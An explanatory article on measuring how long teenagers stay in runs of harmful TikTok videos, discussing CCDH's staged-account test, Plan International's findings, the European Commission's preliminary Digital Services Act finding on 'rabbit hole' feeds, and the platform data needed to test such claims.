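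If the labels are right, this is good evidence that TikTok's safeguards can fail for accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Showing that a failure is possible does not require a representative sample. The published figures are much weaker evidence of how long such a viewer would take to leave harmful content.

Feeds in which one in four posts is harmful can have very different exit times. If the feed showed ten harmful posts in a row and then thirty neutral ones, the average run of harmful posts would be ten posts long. If every fourth post was harmful, the average would be one, and if the order was random, it would be 1.33. CCDH could calculate the actual average from the order of the posts it has already labelled.

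The early warnings measure how quickly accounts reach harmful content, not how long they take to leave it. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page about the report, emphasises that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. These appear to be the fastest results among the six accounts. If each account's chance of seeing such a post stayed constant over time and the average wait was 48 minutes, the fastest of six would still see one after only about eight minutes on average.

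According to CCDH's campaign page, suicide and self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold after the researchers began to simulate worsening body anxiety. Faisal describes the rise as a comparison of the second hour with the first, and Antipov (2026), in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром*, adds that dangerous looksmaxxing posts tripled over the same period. Because the researchers changed their behaviour, the 19-fold figure shows how strongly the feed responded to that change. It can't show how far the feed would have escalated if the accounts had behaved as before.

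Keeping three accounts on their original behaviour would have separated the two. The starting number also matters, since a 19-fold rise could be from 2 posts to 38 or from 20 to 380.

TikTok replied that the experiment did not reflect how teenagers typically use the app and that six simulated accounts could not represent every teenager's experience. It also pointed to the safety features in teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. The objection about typical use is fair if someone quotes the one-in-four figure as the average teenager's risk. If 2% of boys that age behaved like the test accounts and saw 25% harmful posts, while the rest saw 1%, the average would be about 1.5%. But the 2% would still see 25% harmful posts, and they may be the boys most likely to suffer from them.

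Plan International UK, a charity that campaigns for girls' equality, also tested six staged TikTok accounts. Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’* reports that feeds for accounts representing users aged 13 to 16 became "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes. The charity found that the feeds could show increasingly specific and harmful content in under two hours. Accounts representing girls were shown unrealistic beauty standards, and those representing boys were shown misogynistic messages. Comparing two kinds of account is more informative than following one, but with only six accounts, the results could owe a lot to chance.

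Two accounts that behave identically can still receive different videos, so a reliable audit needs several accounts for each behaviour it tests. It also needs to be repeated later, because new trends, changes to the recommender and the removal of videos could all change the result, even if the first audit was accurate at the time. In 2025 Matej Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier TikTok audits that used automated accounts, and found that the results often held only in the short term.

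### The European Commission's preliminary finding

In November 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, through what it calls the "rabbit hole effect". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers repeated exposure harmful when the content involves subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

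According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission also reasoned that if someone repeatedly watches or likes potentially triggering videos, such as ones about weight loss, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. A person may watch such a video because it upsets them, so viewing time alone doesn't show whether they want another.

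The legal case concerns TikTok's response to the risk. Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess such risks diligently, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to do either. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards.

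The Commission can therefore make its case without showing how many videos a typical user watches before leaving, and its short announcement gives no such figure. An exit-time measurement could still be part of an adequate risk assessment, and it would let both sides check whether a safeguard worked.

The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the proposed remedies involve changing how the algorithm prioritises recommendations. An earlier provisional finding, announced in February in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the changes the Commission wanted in that case included disabling infinite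 scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender.

These remedies would act on different parts of the model. Suppose 80% of harmful videos lead to another harmful one, and viewers have a 5% chance of stopping after each video. A run of harmful videos then lasts 4.2 videos on average. Doubling the chance of stopping, perhaps through breaks, shortens the average to 3.6. Cutting the chance of another harmful video from 80% to 60% instead shortens it to 2.3. Breaks would also shorten sessions that contain nothing harmful, whereas a change to the recommender could be limited to sessions that contain harmful videos.

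TikTok disputes the findings and can now examine the evidence and respond. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the Commission, the findings do not prejudge the outcome of the investigation. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Commission officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. Isola argues that the case has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

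### Which claims the measures could settle

Researchers could settle several of these disputes by measuring exit time and total exposure if TikTok supplied the necessary records. The table lists what they would need to test each claim.

| Claim | Useful test | Data needed from TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with harmful videos brings more of them | Run lengths and exposure when the feed's response to viewing time varies at random | Results of randomised experiments |
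| Some minors get long runs of harmful videos | Run lengths and exposure in a random sample of minors' sessions | Every video in order, with times and age bands |
| One in four posts shown to accounts like CCDH's breaks TikTok's rules | The harmful share, with independent labels | The videos, including those later removed |
| Staged accounts behave unlike real teenagers | How many teenagers watch and like similar videos at similar rates | Viewing times, likes and skips |
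| A safeguard works | Exposure for randomly chosen users with and without it | Experiment records, including users who left the app |
| Rabbit holes damage mental health | Neither measure alone | Health data, collected separately with consent |

The records must include videos viewers skipped, since a list of completed views would omit failed attempts to leave. They should also mark which videos the recommender chose and which came from a search, a friend or a followed account. Session start and end times would show which runs were unfinished.

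Estimating how likely long runs are to continue would take far more data than six accounts can provide. If the chance of continuing is about 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 runs. Only about 13% of runs would reach ten videos, so estimating the chance at that length with the same precision would take more than 1,800 runs. CCDH's second hour contained about 750 rule-breaking posts. At an average of five per run, that is 150 runs, of which only about 20 would reach ten. Runs from the same account also tend to resemble each other, so adding accounts would help more than scrolling for longer on existing ones.

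Public information about posts is not enough to measure escape, because it doesn't show which videos appeared in whose feed or in what order. The DSA allows vetted researchers to request non-public data from very large platforms to study risks of this kind. TikTok has already faced an EU inquiry over the simpler matter of researchers' access to its public data, and SCL reports that the Commission adopted provisional findings in October 2025.
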